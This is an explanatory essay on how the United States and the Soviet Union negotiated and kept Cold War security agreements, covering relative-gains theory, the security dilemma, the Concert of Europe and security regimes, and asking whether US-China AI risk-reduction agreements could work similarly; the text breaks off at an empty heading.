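# How the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on security during the Cold War, and whether AI risk-reduction agreements could work the same way

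## Relative gains, the security dilemma and the agreements the superpowers signed

In May 1972, President Richard Nixon travelled to Moscow, where the United States and the Soviet Union signed three security agreements. On 25 May, representatives of the two navies signed safety rules for warships and military aircraft that meet at sea. The next day, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. They did so while the Soviet Union was supplying weapons to North Vietnam and the United States was arming South Vietnam and fighting beside it. Each government also suspected that the other would use any agreement to pull ahead.

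The superpowers reached agreement partly because the Vietnam War pushed Nixon towards a deal. The historian James Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts that Nixon first hoped to use the prospect of nuclear talks to make Moscow lean on North Vietnam, but this achieved little. The war also turned many Americans against new weapons, and in August 1969 the Senate approved money for Nixon's missile defence system by just one vote. By late 1970 the White House was short of successes, so it sped up the talks. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about what he signed, but Congress was unlikely to pay for more weapons instead. Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing arsenal into diplomatic standing. The two countries agreed on naval rules because their ships had been colliding.

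Both governments had reasons to want an agreement in 1972, but each could still suspect that the other would gain more from it.

### What each side feared

Absolute gains are what a state gains from an agreement compared with having none, whatever its rival gains. The 1963 hotline, a direct line between the two governments, is perhaps the purest Cold War example. In October 1962, American reconnaissance flights found Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* describes a thirteen-day standoff before Moscow agreed to remove the missiles. The hotline then made each side safer by giving it a quick way to reach the other, and neither side lost anything by the other having it too.

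Relative gains are what one state gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains. Nixon was thinking about relative gains when he wrote to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that the Soviets had caught up in long-range weapons: "We must see that the gap is not widened on the other side." A government that thinks this way may reject a deal that would help both countries if its rival would gain more, because the rival could turn its larger share into military power. Scholars disagree about how often this worry blocks agreement.

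Concern about relative gains can also help to win support for an agreement. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, defended the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He told the Senate that the treaty might increase American superiority, since the United States was better at underground tests, which were still allowed. Taken alone, that would be a reason for Moscow to refuse. But Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that the ban also limited the danger of a nuclear-armed West Germany, which Soviet leaders dreaded. Both superpowers could gain on third countries at the same time, even if one of them gained slightly more.

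These calculations arose from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) contrasts it with life inside a country. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else, whereas a navy strong enough to guard a country's shipping is also strong enough to raid another country's coast. Missile defence created the same problem in the Cold War. Defences around Soviet cities would have protected Soviet civilians but weakened the American threat to retaliate, on which American safety depended.

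Jervis uses a British army memorandum of 1903 to show how officials reason in a security dilemma. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, was weighing a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He compared three cases, in which only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. He reasoned that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing but would be much better placed than if Russia built alone, so he favoured the railway. He never listed the case in which neither country built. An arms agreement is meant to make that fourth case possible, which is difficult because each side must believe the other will hold back too.

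In Jervis's account, the main driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back while the other side did not. Americans disagreed about the extent of this harm when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Jervis concludes that cooperation works best when a state would not suffer greatly if the other cheated, but would suffer greatly in the long run if the agreement collapsed. He thought mutual deterrence came close to meeting these conditions. In 1972 each superpower had more than a thousand launchers for land-based long-range missiles, so a few dozen hidden ones would not have let either side disarm the other.

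Cheating and unequal gains are separate worries. A rival might break an agreement in secret, or it might comply fully and still gain more because the terms suit its forces better. Inspectors can help with cheating but not with unequal terms. Jervis mostly discusses exploitation, but in a footnote to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* he acknowledges that his argument about benefits to the other state assumes they will not strengthen it enough to make it a greater menace later.

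### Terms for the agreements themselves

The obvious remedy for lopsided terms is parity, a rough equality of forces that both sides accept as the basis of a deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the missile agreements of 1972, began only after the Soviet Union had reached parity with the United States in long-range nuclear forces.

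Agreeing on parity in principle is much easier than agreeing on how to measure it. Richard Dean Burns's *Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a 1927 naval conference in Geneva where American and British experts both accepted parity but could not agree on what it meant. The Americans demanded mathematical equality and wanted fewer, larger cruisers, while the British wanted more, smaller ones to protect their empire's sea routes. The talks deadlocked, even though the two countries were far friendlier than the superpowers ever were.

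Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) defines arms control more broadly, as every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The narrower definition usefully separates limits on missiles from other forms of cooperation, such as a telephone line between the two sides. Arms control differs from disarmament under either definition. Burns points out that most arms controllers wanted nuclear deterrence to work better and only occasionally sought cuts.

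A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as notification or a communication line, that makes each side less likely to misread the other without limiting forces. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, for example, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it did not directly affect the size or weaponry of either navy.

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. To verify the 1972 missile limits, the two governments relied on national technical means, which were their own satellites, radars and listening posts operating from outside the other's territory. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they also accepted on-site inspection, in which each side's inspectors visit the places where the other keeps its weapons.

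### The main agreements, 1963 to 1989

| Agreement | What the two sides agreed | Did it limit forces? | How each side checked it | Still in force in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between the two governments for use in a crisis | No | Tests of the line itself | No withdrawal announced |
| Accident measures, 1971 | Safeguards against accidental use of nuclear weapons, and immediate warning of a dangerous accident | No | Notices and consultation | No withdrawal announced |
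| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet on or over the high seas | No | Reports through naval attachés; yearly review meetings | No withdrawal announced |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | No nationwide missile defence; two sites each | Yes | National technical means | No: the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles | Yes | National technical means | No: its term ended in 1977 |
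| SALT II, 1979 | Equal ceilings on long-range missile launchers and bombers | Yes, on paper | National technical means, with agreed counting rules | No: it never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | Yes | On-site inspection for 13 years, and national technical means | No: it lapsed in 2019 when the United States withdrew, alleging Russian violations |
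| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | An office in each capital to exchange notices, including those of missile launches | No | The exchange of notices itself | No withdrawal announced |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | Rules for forces operating close to each other in peacetime | No | Joint Military Commission, meeting at least yearly | No withdrawal announced |

These agreements fall into three kinds. The hotline, the accident measures and the risk reduction centres deal with communication, either obliging governments to talk or giving them the equipment to do it. Incidents at Sea and the 1989 agreement set rules of conduct, which restrict what each side's forces may do near the other's without reducing those forces. The ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement, SALT II and the INF Treaty limit weapons.

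Burns divides the agreements more finely, into six categories that run from limits on armaments to the laws of war. He would probably put the communication agreements and the rules of conduct together under "stabilizing the international environment". They are worth separating because they require different actions from a government, which can install a hotline without giving any order to a ship's captain. The categories still overlap, as Burns says his own do. The Incidents at Sea agreement set up a reporting channel as well as rules, and the accident measures agreement also required each side to guard its own weapons better.

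The 1989 agreement shows that rules of conduct can be detailed without limiting the size of armies. *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, covers four things that forces might do near each other in peacetime: straying into the other's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side in zones that both have marked for special caution, and interfering with its command networks. It sets out how to respond to several of these. If one side's personnel believe that a laser is endangering them, they must try at once to contact the other side, which must then investigate and stop if the danger is real. A side that detects interference with its command networks may inform the other but does not have to, and the other must end the interference if it finds itself responsible.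 Neither procedure requires proof of intent. Either government can leave on six months' notice, and both keep the right of self-defence.

The last column of the table shows that every agreement that limited weapons has ended, while neither government has publicly withdrawn from any of the others. But an agreement can formally survive long gaps in contact. Some 45 years after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, the U.S. Naval Institute described the Americans and the Russians as still meeting regularly, though with past breaks of several years.

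The contrast has persisted. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces, and stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges. But both governments said they would keep notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. That agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, reaffirms the accident measures and Incidents at Sea agreements. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

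An agreement that lasts has not necessarily succeeded. A promise to send a notice may last because it is easy to keep, while a missile limit comes under strain because it stops a government from building something it wants. It is also unclear how much the Cold War limits stopped. The Congressional Research Service judges that they rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much, though the talks were often one of the few channels of communication between the two countries. PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* reports that the Soviet Union had more than 40,000 warheads and the United States more than 20,000 in 1986, compared with 5,459 for Russia and 5,177 for the United States in March 2025. It credits a series of arms control agreements for the drop, but most of the drop came after the Cold War had ended, when the fear of losing ground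 to the other side had eased.

American and Chinese officials have since begun to discuss artificial intelligence in some of the same terms. They met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Which features of the Cold War agreements allowed two governments that expected the worst of each other to sign and keep them? Could agreements on AI have those features too, whether they set up a channel for reporting incidents, lay down rules of conduct, or limit development and military use?

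## When concern about relative gains blocks an agreement

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states worry about relative gains because no higher authority exists to protect them. An insecure state therefore has to ask whether both sides will gain from a deal and which will gain more.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used the relative-gains argument against scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who thought that institutions could get states to cooperate by making cheating less attractive. Grieco replied that they had misread the realists, and that even a state certain its partner would comply might refuse to cooperate because the partner could still gain more.

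### How much the rival's gain counts

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, asked when this worry would actually stop a deal. Suppose a state gains a from an agreement and its rival gains b. The state gives a weight of r, somewhere between 0 and 1, to the gap between them, and the remaining weight to its own gain. The deal is then worth

(1 − r)·a + r·(a − b) = a − r·b

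A state with r at 0 ignores its rival's gain, while one with r at 1 cares only about the gap between their gains. Grieco's formula was V − k(W − V), where V is the state's payoff, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to the difference. Dividing this by 1 + k gives Snidal's expression, with r equal to k/(1 + k). Grieco and Snidal could therefore use the same formula and still disagree about how often concern about relative gains matters.

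If a deal is worth 3 to one state and 5 to the other, and each state subtracts r times its rival's gain from its own, the state that gains less values the deal at 3 − 5r. It signs only if r is below 0.6. Its rival values the deal at 5 − 3r and would sign at any r from 0 to 1. If both gain the same amount, both sign at any r below 1. Two states with r at 0.8 would therefore fail to agree on the deal worth 3 and 5 but would accept one worth only 2 to each. This may be part of the appeal of parity, since governments that fear falling behind will give up some of the total benefit to keep the shares even.

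They could also keep the larger deal and use a side payment to make the gains more equal. With r still at 0.8, the state gaining 3 needs a transfer of about 0.56 before it will sign, and its rival would transfer as much as 1.44 to save the deal. Few governments would pay an adversary in cash, but they might make a concession on another weapon. Suppose a missile agreement is worth 3 to one side and 5 to the other, while a bomber agreement is worth 5 and 3. Each side would veto the agreement that gives it less, but both would sign a package of the two, which gives each side 8.

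Jervis describes a trade of this kind between the United States and Japan. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet would be too small to beat the American fleet far from Japan, and an American fleet without fortified bases would struggle to attack Japan. But such a balance can depend on a small difference in fleet size. At the London naval conference of 1930, the Japanese wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the Americans insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible.

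Side payments also give the two sides something new to argue about, because any transfer between 0.56 and 1.44 would save the deal in the example, and each side would prefer a different one. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states typically bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt before they face the problem of enforcing it. A long future gives states more reason to keep a deal, but Fearon points out that it also gives them more reason to hold out for better terms.

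*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and treats any division of a good as inherently relative. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it held and India settled for less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. This view seems right for territory but is less convincing for the hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to divide.

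Snidal found that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. Extending the formula to include a third state that stays outside the deal shows why. Suppose the state that gains 3 compares itself with the average of its two rivals. One rival gains 5 and the other gains nothing, so the average is 2.5 and the deal is worth 3 − 2.5r. The state now signs at any r, because it falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of the outsider.

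Arthur Stein (1982) argues in *Coordination and collaboration* that in a world of three or more states, one state's gain cannot be the other's loss in every pair. If the second and third states both gain whenever the first loses, those two share an interest.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answers with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on those assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, his result gives only limited reason to expect cooperation during the Cold War. Worry about a third country could give Moscow an extra reason to agree, as the prospect of a nuclear-armed West Germany did with the 1963 test ban, but in long-range nuclear weapons each superpower had one rival that mattered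 far more than the rest. That is close to the two-state case, in which Snidal expects relative gains to obstruct cooperation.

### When a lead is worth having

Snidal's formula doesn't explain why r would be high or low. Robert Powell offered an answer in another 1991 article, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in his model care only about what they themselves end up with, so they worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could turn it into a military advantage and use that advantage without unacceptable losses.

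In the deal worth 3 and 5, the rival might be able to use its lead to seize something worth 4 from the other state. If the rival would lose 6 in the war, it has no reason to attack, and the other state can safely take its gain of 3. If the rival would lose only 1, it will attack, and the other state will end up with 3 − 4 = −1. In that case the other state refuses the deal, even though it does not care about the gap for its own sake. In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) criticised Grieco for writing as though all models needed a separate term for relative gains, when only some do.

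If leaders simply dislike falling behind, a negotiator can help only by making the terms more equal. If they fear what a rival could do with its lead, a negotiator can also try to make the lead harder to use. Nuclear weapons partly had this effect for the superpowers. Jervis reasons that when each side can retaliate after any attack, it can offset a rival's heavy spending on a first strike by spending much less to protect its own missiles. Extra missiles then give a government little advantage it can use.

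Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Prestige may be one of them. Jervis discusses the worry that American allies and neutral countries would see a Soviet lead in missile numbers as a sign that the United States had given up the competition, even if it could still retaliate. He replied that outsiders took their ideas about the nuclear balance largely from American debate, so American officials could weaken the belief by refusing to endorse it. This seems a little optimistic, because officials who call a Soviet lead harmless risk losing the next election.

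### The temptation to cheat

Equal terms do not remove the temptation to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the problem with two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing, so both confess, though both would have preferred that they both stay silent.

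Jervis applies this to states. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with the state's own choice written first. In an arms agreement, DC means that a state cheats while its rival complies, and CD means the reverse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state ranks the outcomes from best to worst as DC, CC, DD, CD. Jervis contrasts this with the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each may be tempted to leave and chase a rabbit. In that game CC ranks first, so a state defects only if it doubts that the others will cooperate.

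A government can make cooperation more likely by changing these payoffs, including its rival's. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union built better-protected missiles. Moscow would then have less to fear from cooperating, although Washington would lose some power to coerce it. Jervis warns that a state that looks too eager to cooperate invites its rival to demand more.

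Repetition also changes the sum. Let T be the payoff from cheating a rival that complies, R the payoff when both comply and P the payoff when both cheat. Set T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1. Suppose that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, and that each state multiplies next year's payoff by a discount factor d, which is close to 1 if it is patient. Complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating now is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

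3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which gives d ≥ 0.5

In general, d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). If the states can cut T from 5 to 4, perhaps by making a stolen lead harder to use, the threshold falls to one third.

Concern about relative gains raises the discount factor needed to sustain an agreement. Suppose both states have an r of 0.5, and a state that complies while its rival cheats gets 0. Successful cheating is still worth 5, because the victim gains nothing. Mutual compliance drops from 3 to 1.5, because each state subtracts half its rival's gain from its own, and mutual cheating drops from 1 to 0.5. The required discount factor is then about 0.78. A treaty with equal terms can therefore be harder to keep when the two sides fear each other's gains.

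The calculation also shows the value of early detection. If a state can cheat for two years before its rival notices, it receives the payoff of 5 twice, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. With three years it reaches 0.79. Even imperfect inspection helps if it shortens the time a state can cheat unnoticed.

Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has complied and loses little if it has not. This helps because the steps come closer together; shrinking every payoff in proportion would not change the threshold. A state that values next year's payoffs at only 0.4 of this year's would cheat on a yearly exchange, but with twelve monthly exchanges, the discount factor from one to the next is about 0.93. Small steps may also lower T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, because a government can do little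 with an advantage of two or three missiles. Dividing the transaction does not help if a single act of cheating could decide the contest.

Stein doubts that states often cooperate this way without a formal agreement. The argument depends on the game having no known end, but states can disappear. He also thinks the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation will lead states to defect. Even patient states may not cooperate, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat can go on cheating indefinitely.

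Some historical evidence suggests that patience and the ability to detect cheating help cooperation. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, McDonnell (2023) examined three early attempts at nuclear cooperation. He concluded that cooperation was more likely to start and last when relative material gains did not seem relevant, policymakers took a long view and cheating was hard to hide. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years, but uncertainty about how to verify a ban and domestic pressure to resume testing hampered the talks, and Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. McDonnell also advises against inspection so intrusive that it becomes a source of intelligence, because that intelligence would itself be a relative gain.

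### Attack, defence and Jervis's four worlds

The payoffs depend partly on the weapons. Jervis describes four possible worlds, based on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a state can tell if a rival is preparing to attack or to defend.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | The most dangerous world. States that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors and may strike first. | The security dilemma remains, but both sides can feel safe with roughly equal forces. |
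| **Attack and defence look different** | States can arm without alarming each other, but aggression may still pay. A rival's purchases give warning. | The safest world. States can protect themselves cheaply, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they build. |

Jervis thinks that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world, because leaders believed that the side which attacked first would win quickly. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. He argues that if leaders had understood the weapons they already had, they would have been in the safest world, with no reason to rush. Leaders' beliefs about a weapon may therefore matter as much as what it can do, which is a problem when the weapon is new.

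Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive" in Jervis's scheme. A weapon that can hit only cities is defensive, because a government can credibly threaten to use it only in retaliation. A system that protects cities is offensive, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Submarine-based missiles came closest to the safest world. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could do little against the other side's submarines, so each government could add more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles were harder to classify, because a government could use them either to retaliate or to strike first at the other side's missiles. The problem grew when engineers put several separately targeted warheads on one missile, because one missile could then destroy several of the enemy's.

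If both sides want to keep what they have and can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, the obvious agreement is a ban on offensive weapons. Jervis notes that such treaties are rare and gives the 1922 naval agreements and the ABM Treaty as examples. He suggests that states may not always want their rivals to be secure, or may be unable to tell the weapons apart. Tanks, for example, can serve either purpose. They led the German advance through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve could have cut it off.

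Arms that nobody means to use can still make cooperation harder. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states are unsure whether their rivals want more territory. When a state pays for arms to deter a rival, the status quo becomes less valuable to it, which gives the rival more to fear.

### What to expect from each kind of agreement

Stein separates two problems that call for different agreements. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid the same disaster and need to coordinate. In a dilemma of common interests, both would gain from restraint, but each is tempted to cheat, so they need monitoring. Coordination agreements can be self-enforcing because a state that breaks one immediately hurts itself, like a driver who crosses into oncoming traffic. Grieco objects that Stein assumes states care only about their own returns. This is a fair objection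 for arms limits, but it matters less where both sides would suffer the same disaster.

A communication line is close to pure coordination. Rivals should be able to agree on one even when r is close to 1, and keep the agreement without inspectors, because the benefits are about equal and neither government gains by secretly failing to install its end. A promise to report accidents is less secure, because a report may reveal a weakness and the government that had the accident may be the only one that knows of it. Governments should be most likely to keep the promise when the other side would notice the accident anyway. The same reasoning would apply to AI incidents.

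Rules of conduct for ships and aircraft fit the game of Chicken, because both captains want to avoid a collision but each would prefer the other to turn away. Stein notes that an arrangement in which both give way does not enforce itself, because either side can still gain by holding its course. The two navies therefore need some way to make and answer complaints. They need inspectors less, since the other crew sees a violation as it happens, and encounters are frequent enough that little depends on any one of them. Such rules would probably work less well for conduct that the other side cannot see or cannot trace to a government. They would also probably be harder to agree if one side depends much more than the other on the behaviour they forbid.

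Limits on weapons are the hardest agreements to reach because a government must believe both that the terms will not leave it behind and that it will catch cheating before the other side gains an advantage. Negotiators are therefore likely to need parity or a trade across weapon types, as well as verification. Even if neither side cheats, a new weapon may upset the balance that made the terms acceptable. Limits should be easiest to accept when both sides can retaliate after any attack, because a small hidden force then changes little. A government that believes a small lead could decide a war has reason to refuse a limit even with good inspection, since it might discover the cheating too late to recover.

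## Jervis's idea of a security regime and the dispute over the superpowers

In *Security regimes* (1982), Jervis defined a security regime as principles, rules and norms that let states restrain themselves in the belief that others will reciprocate. He added that this had to be more than the pursuit of short-run self-interest. Two rivals may keep an agreement simply because neither would currently gain by breaking it, and they may stop if that changes. Jervis asked whether states could ever restrain themselves more reliably than this.

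*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) distinguishes regimes from agreements. Governments may make an agreement once and for a single purpose, whereas a regime helps them reach further agreements and should outlast shifts in power and interest. Jervis did not count the two sides' restraint in the Korean War as a regime. They refrained from bombing certain sanctuaries, but he thought they did so from short-term calculation and behaved differently when the calculation changed.

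### What a security regime requires

Jervis thought regimes were harder to build in security than in economics. Security is more competitive because of the security dilemma. Mistakes are also more serious, since a government may lose its country by misjudging an army but only money by misjudging a trading partner. Governments also struggle to judge how much security they have or need, because only a war really tests their estimates. Jervis qualified the contrast in a note, saying that the difficulty depends on how sharply interests conflict and that some security issues divide states less than some economic ones do.

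Jervis set four conditions for a security regime. First, the great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each does as it likes. Second, each must believe that the others also value mutual security, which is difficult when a government that wants only safety cannot easily prove it. Third, no major power can believe that expansion is the best route to safety. This condition can fail if leaders think, as they did before 1914, that attack has the advantage. Fourth, governments must see serious drawbacks both in war and in pursuing security alone. A government that feared only war could build up its own forces and rely on deterrence, without anyone's cooperation.

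### The Concert of Europe

Jervis's example of a working security regime was the Concert of Europe, which Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia formed after defeating Napoleon's France. In November 1815 they agreed to meet periodically, and in 1818 they admitted France. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 meetings that scholars widely count as part of the system. The Concert had no permanent staff and few written procedures. Its central rule was that no power would change Europe's borders without the others' consent, or at least without consulting them.

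The powers often passed up gains they could have made. Russia repeatedly declined to exploit the weakening Ottoman Empire when its partners urged restraint, including during the Greek war of independence. In Lascurettes's judgement, Britain could easily have made the Netherlands a satellite, but it supported neutrality instead.

The European powers also addressed the fear that one of them would gain more than the rest. When Britain, France and Russia joined forces to make Turkey grant Greek independence, they promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or commercial privileges that other nations could not equally obtain. The five powers made a similar promise over Belgium. They often negotiated with Turkey jointly, partly to put more pressure on it and partly so that each could see what the others were getting. Jervis (1985), in *From Balance to Concert*, concedes that the promises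 may have become a ritual through repetition, but he thinks they were still hard to break lightly.

Statesmen even warned one another of moves they knew the others would dislike. They gave up the advantage of surprise, but they could learn how the others would respond while there was still time to change course.

Such restraint is rare. Jervis counts only three concerts in modern history: 1815 to 1854 (strongest until 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946. He admits that the last two barely began. All three followed a major war against a state that had tried to dominate the others.

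In an ordinary balance of power, any state may become an ally and war is a normal tool of policy. The struggle against Napoleon changed both assumptions. The victors had formed unusually close ties, saw France as a special danger, and had learned how much damage a long war could do. They also feared that war would bring revolution. As late as 1854, the King of Prussia promised "from pure love of Prussia" to defend Austria against revolution, though he found Austria scheming and inconvenient.

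All this made a quarrel among the allies more dangerous, because France could exploit it. It also made cheating less attractive, because a state that cheated one partner could expect the others to oppose it, and it made cooperation safer, because a state that was let down would not face the consequences alone. France had its own reasons for restraint. The peace terms were moderate, and its restored monarchy could hardly fight another large war without a mobilisation that might bring the revolutionaries back.

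Scholars disagree about how much the Concert contributed to peace. Lascurettes describes realists who dismiss it as high-minded rhetoric or as the old balance of power under another name. He replies that Europe's borders changed very little between 1815 and 1853 and that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859. Those facts don't settle the matter, because exhausted governments might have avoided war without any shared rules. Jervis quotes the historian W. N. Medlicott, who thought that peace had maintained the Concert rather than the reverse. Jervis partly agrees, but answers that a desire for peace does not tell statesmen how to keep it. Cases in which a power gave up an available gain are better evidence, although Russia may sometimes have held back because it feared a fight with Britain.

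Scholars also disagree about what causes concerts. *From Balance to Concert* attributes them to the international system, whereas *Explaining the emergence of great power concerts* attributes them to features of the states themselves. Jervis partly concedes the second view when he discusses the years after 1918. Germany remained whole and potentially dangerous, so his theory would predict a lasting concert. He explains the failure partly by the withdrawal of the United States and Russia, for domestic political reasons that his theory does not cover.

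The first concert decayed as memories of the war faded and leaders who had not lived through the fighting took over. Each government remembered its own sacrifices better than those of its partners, and France came to look like a normal state. Partners could also become too sure of each other. In the late 1840s the French prime minister assumed that Britain would never risk a permanent break and that acting alone in Spain would cool relations only temporarily. Many in Britain made the same assumption about France, and relations broke down.

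Lascurettes puts more weight on domestic politics. After revolutions broke out in several countries in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to reverse by force any revolution that threatened other states. Britain refused to accept this as a general rule. The revolutions of 1848 drove out the Austrian statesman Klemens von Metternich, the last of the Concert's founders still in power. The new leaders depended more on public opinion and found it harder to justify concessions to foreign governments that their voters disliked. In 1853 an obscure quarrel between France and Russia grew into the Crimean War, with Britain on the French side.

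### Why the superpowers fell short

The victors of 1945 lacked most of what had held the Concert together. With only two major powers left, neither could count on others to limit the damage if its rival cheated. The division of Germany also removed their common danger. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, anticipated this in May 1946, when he described a single Germany as "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together". And the war had left the Soviet Union so weak that, in Jervis's view, it could not risk arrangements that would open it to Western influence.

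During the Cold War, nuclear weapons made war look ruinous but made pursuing security alone look fairly safe, because each superpower could protect its most important interests by threatening to retaliate. Only half of Jervis's fourth condition therefore held. After 1815, by contrast, no great power except possibly Britain could have kept itself secure alone.

Jervis therefore concluded in 1982 that the superpowers did not have a security regime. He thought their rules had little autonomy, meaning that power and immediate interest could explain most of what the two governments did. A shared wish to avoid nuclear war was not enough to create one, because one side could prevent a war by backing down, so the more a government feared war, the more its rival might be tempted to press it for concessions.

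Statements of principle did little to change this. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a declaration that rejected efforts by either country to gain unilateral advantage at the other's expense. The declaration resembled the promises over Greece and Belgium. But in October 1973 the two governments armed opposite sides in a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

One superpower could also hold back without the other recognising it as restraint. The United States cut its spending on long-range nuclear weapons between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, but Jervis thinks Soviet leaders probably believed it was forced to, first by the cost of the Vietnam War and then by public opposition. They had no reason to think that American behaviour depended on their own. In a security regime, each side has to believe that the other is holding back on condition that it does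 the same.

### Nye's reply

The political scientist Joseph Nye agreed that no regime governed the relationship as a whole, but in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) he argued that partial regimes had developed within it. He looked at five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. He found that the two governments had learned to different degrees in each, and that their learning and the regimes had influenced each other.

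Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it recognises that its goals conflict and changes its priorities. A general who moves missiles out of reach of an attack has learned something simple, but it takes more complex learning for a government to decide that it is safer if its rival's missiles are out of reach too.

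Soviet officers were still arguing over the destructive power of nuclear weapons 20 years after Hiroshima. Nye cites General Talenskii, who wrote in 1965 that it was a dangerous illusion to think thermonuclear war could still serve politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Leaders could see that a nuclear war would be a disaster for their own country without resolving this argument or signing anything.

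Control meant preventing an accidental or unauthorised launch. The two governments had much to learn from each other and little to lose by sharing what they knew, since an accident by either side would endanger both. Cooperation in this area produced the hotline and the accident measures of 1971. Both also had reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and in 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without such weapons promised not to acquire them. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev praised the non-proliferation "regime" as an instrument of peace.

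Learning was slower to affect the arms race. In March 1970 a US Senate committee called for a halt to tests of missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads, but the 1972 agreements did not ban these missiles. They did limit missile defences. Nye draws on a 1986 paper in which Condoleezza Rice, then a political scientist at Stanford, treats SALT as a limited security regime.

One side could learn from the other how to design deterrent forces without either accepting a rule. American Air Force officers decided that missiles carried on trains might be safe enough in garrison after they saw the Soviet Union keep its SS-24 missiles there. They learned a better way to protect a weapon, but neither side was obliged to build fewer. Some critics doubted that Soviet thinking had changed much, and Nye points readers to the strategist Colin Gray for a sceptical view.

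### How to tell a regime from a calculation

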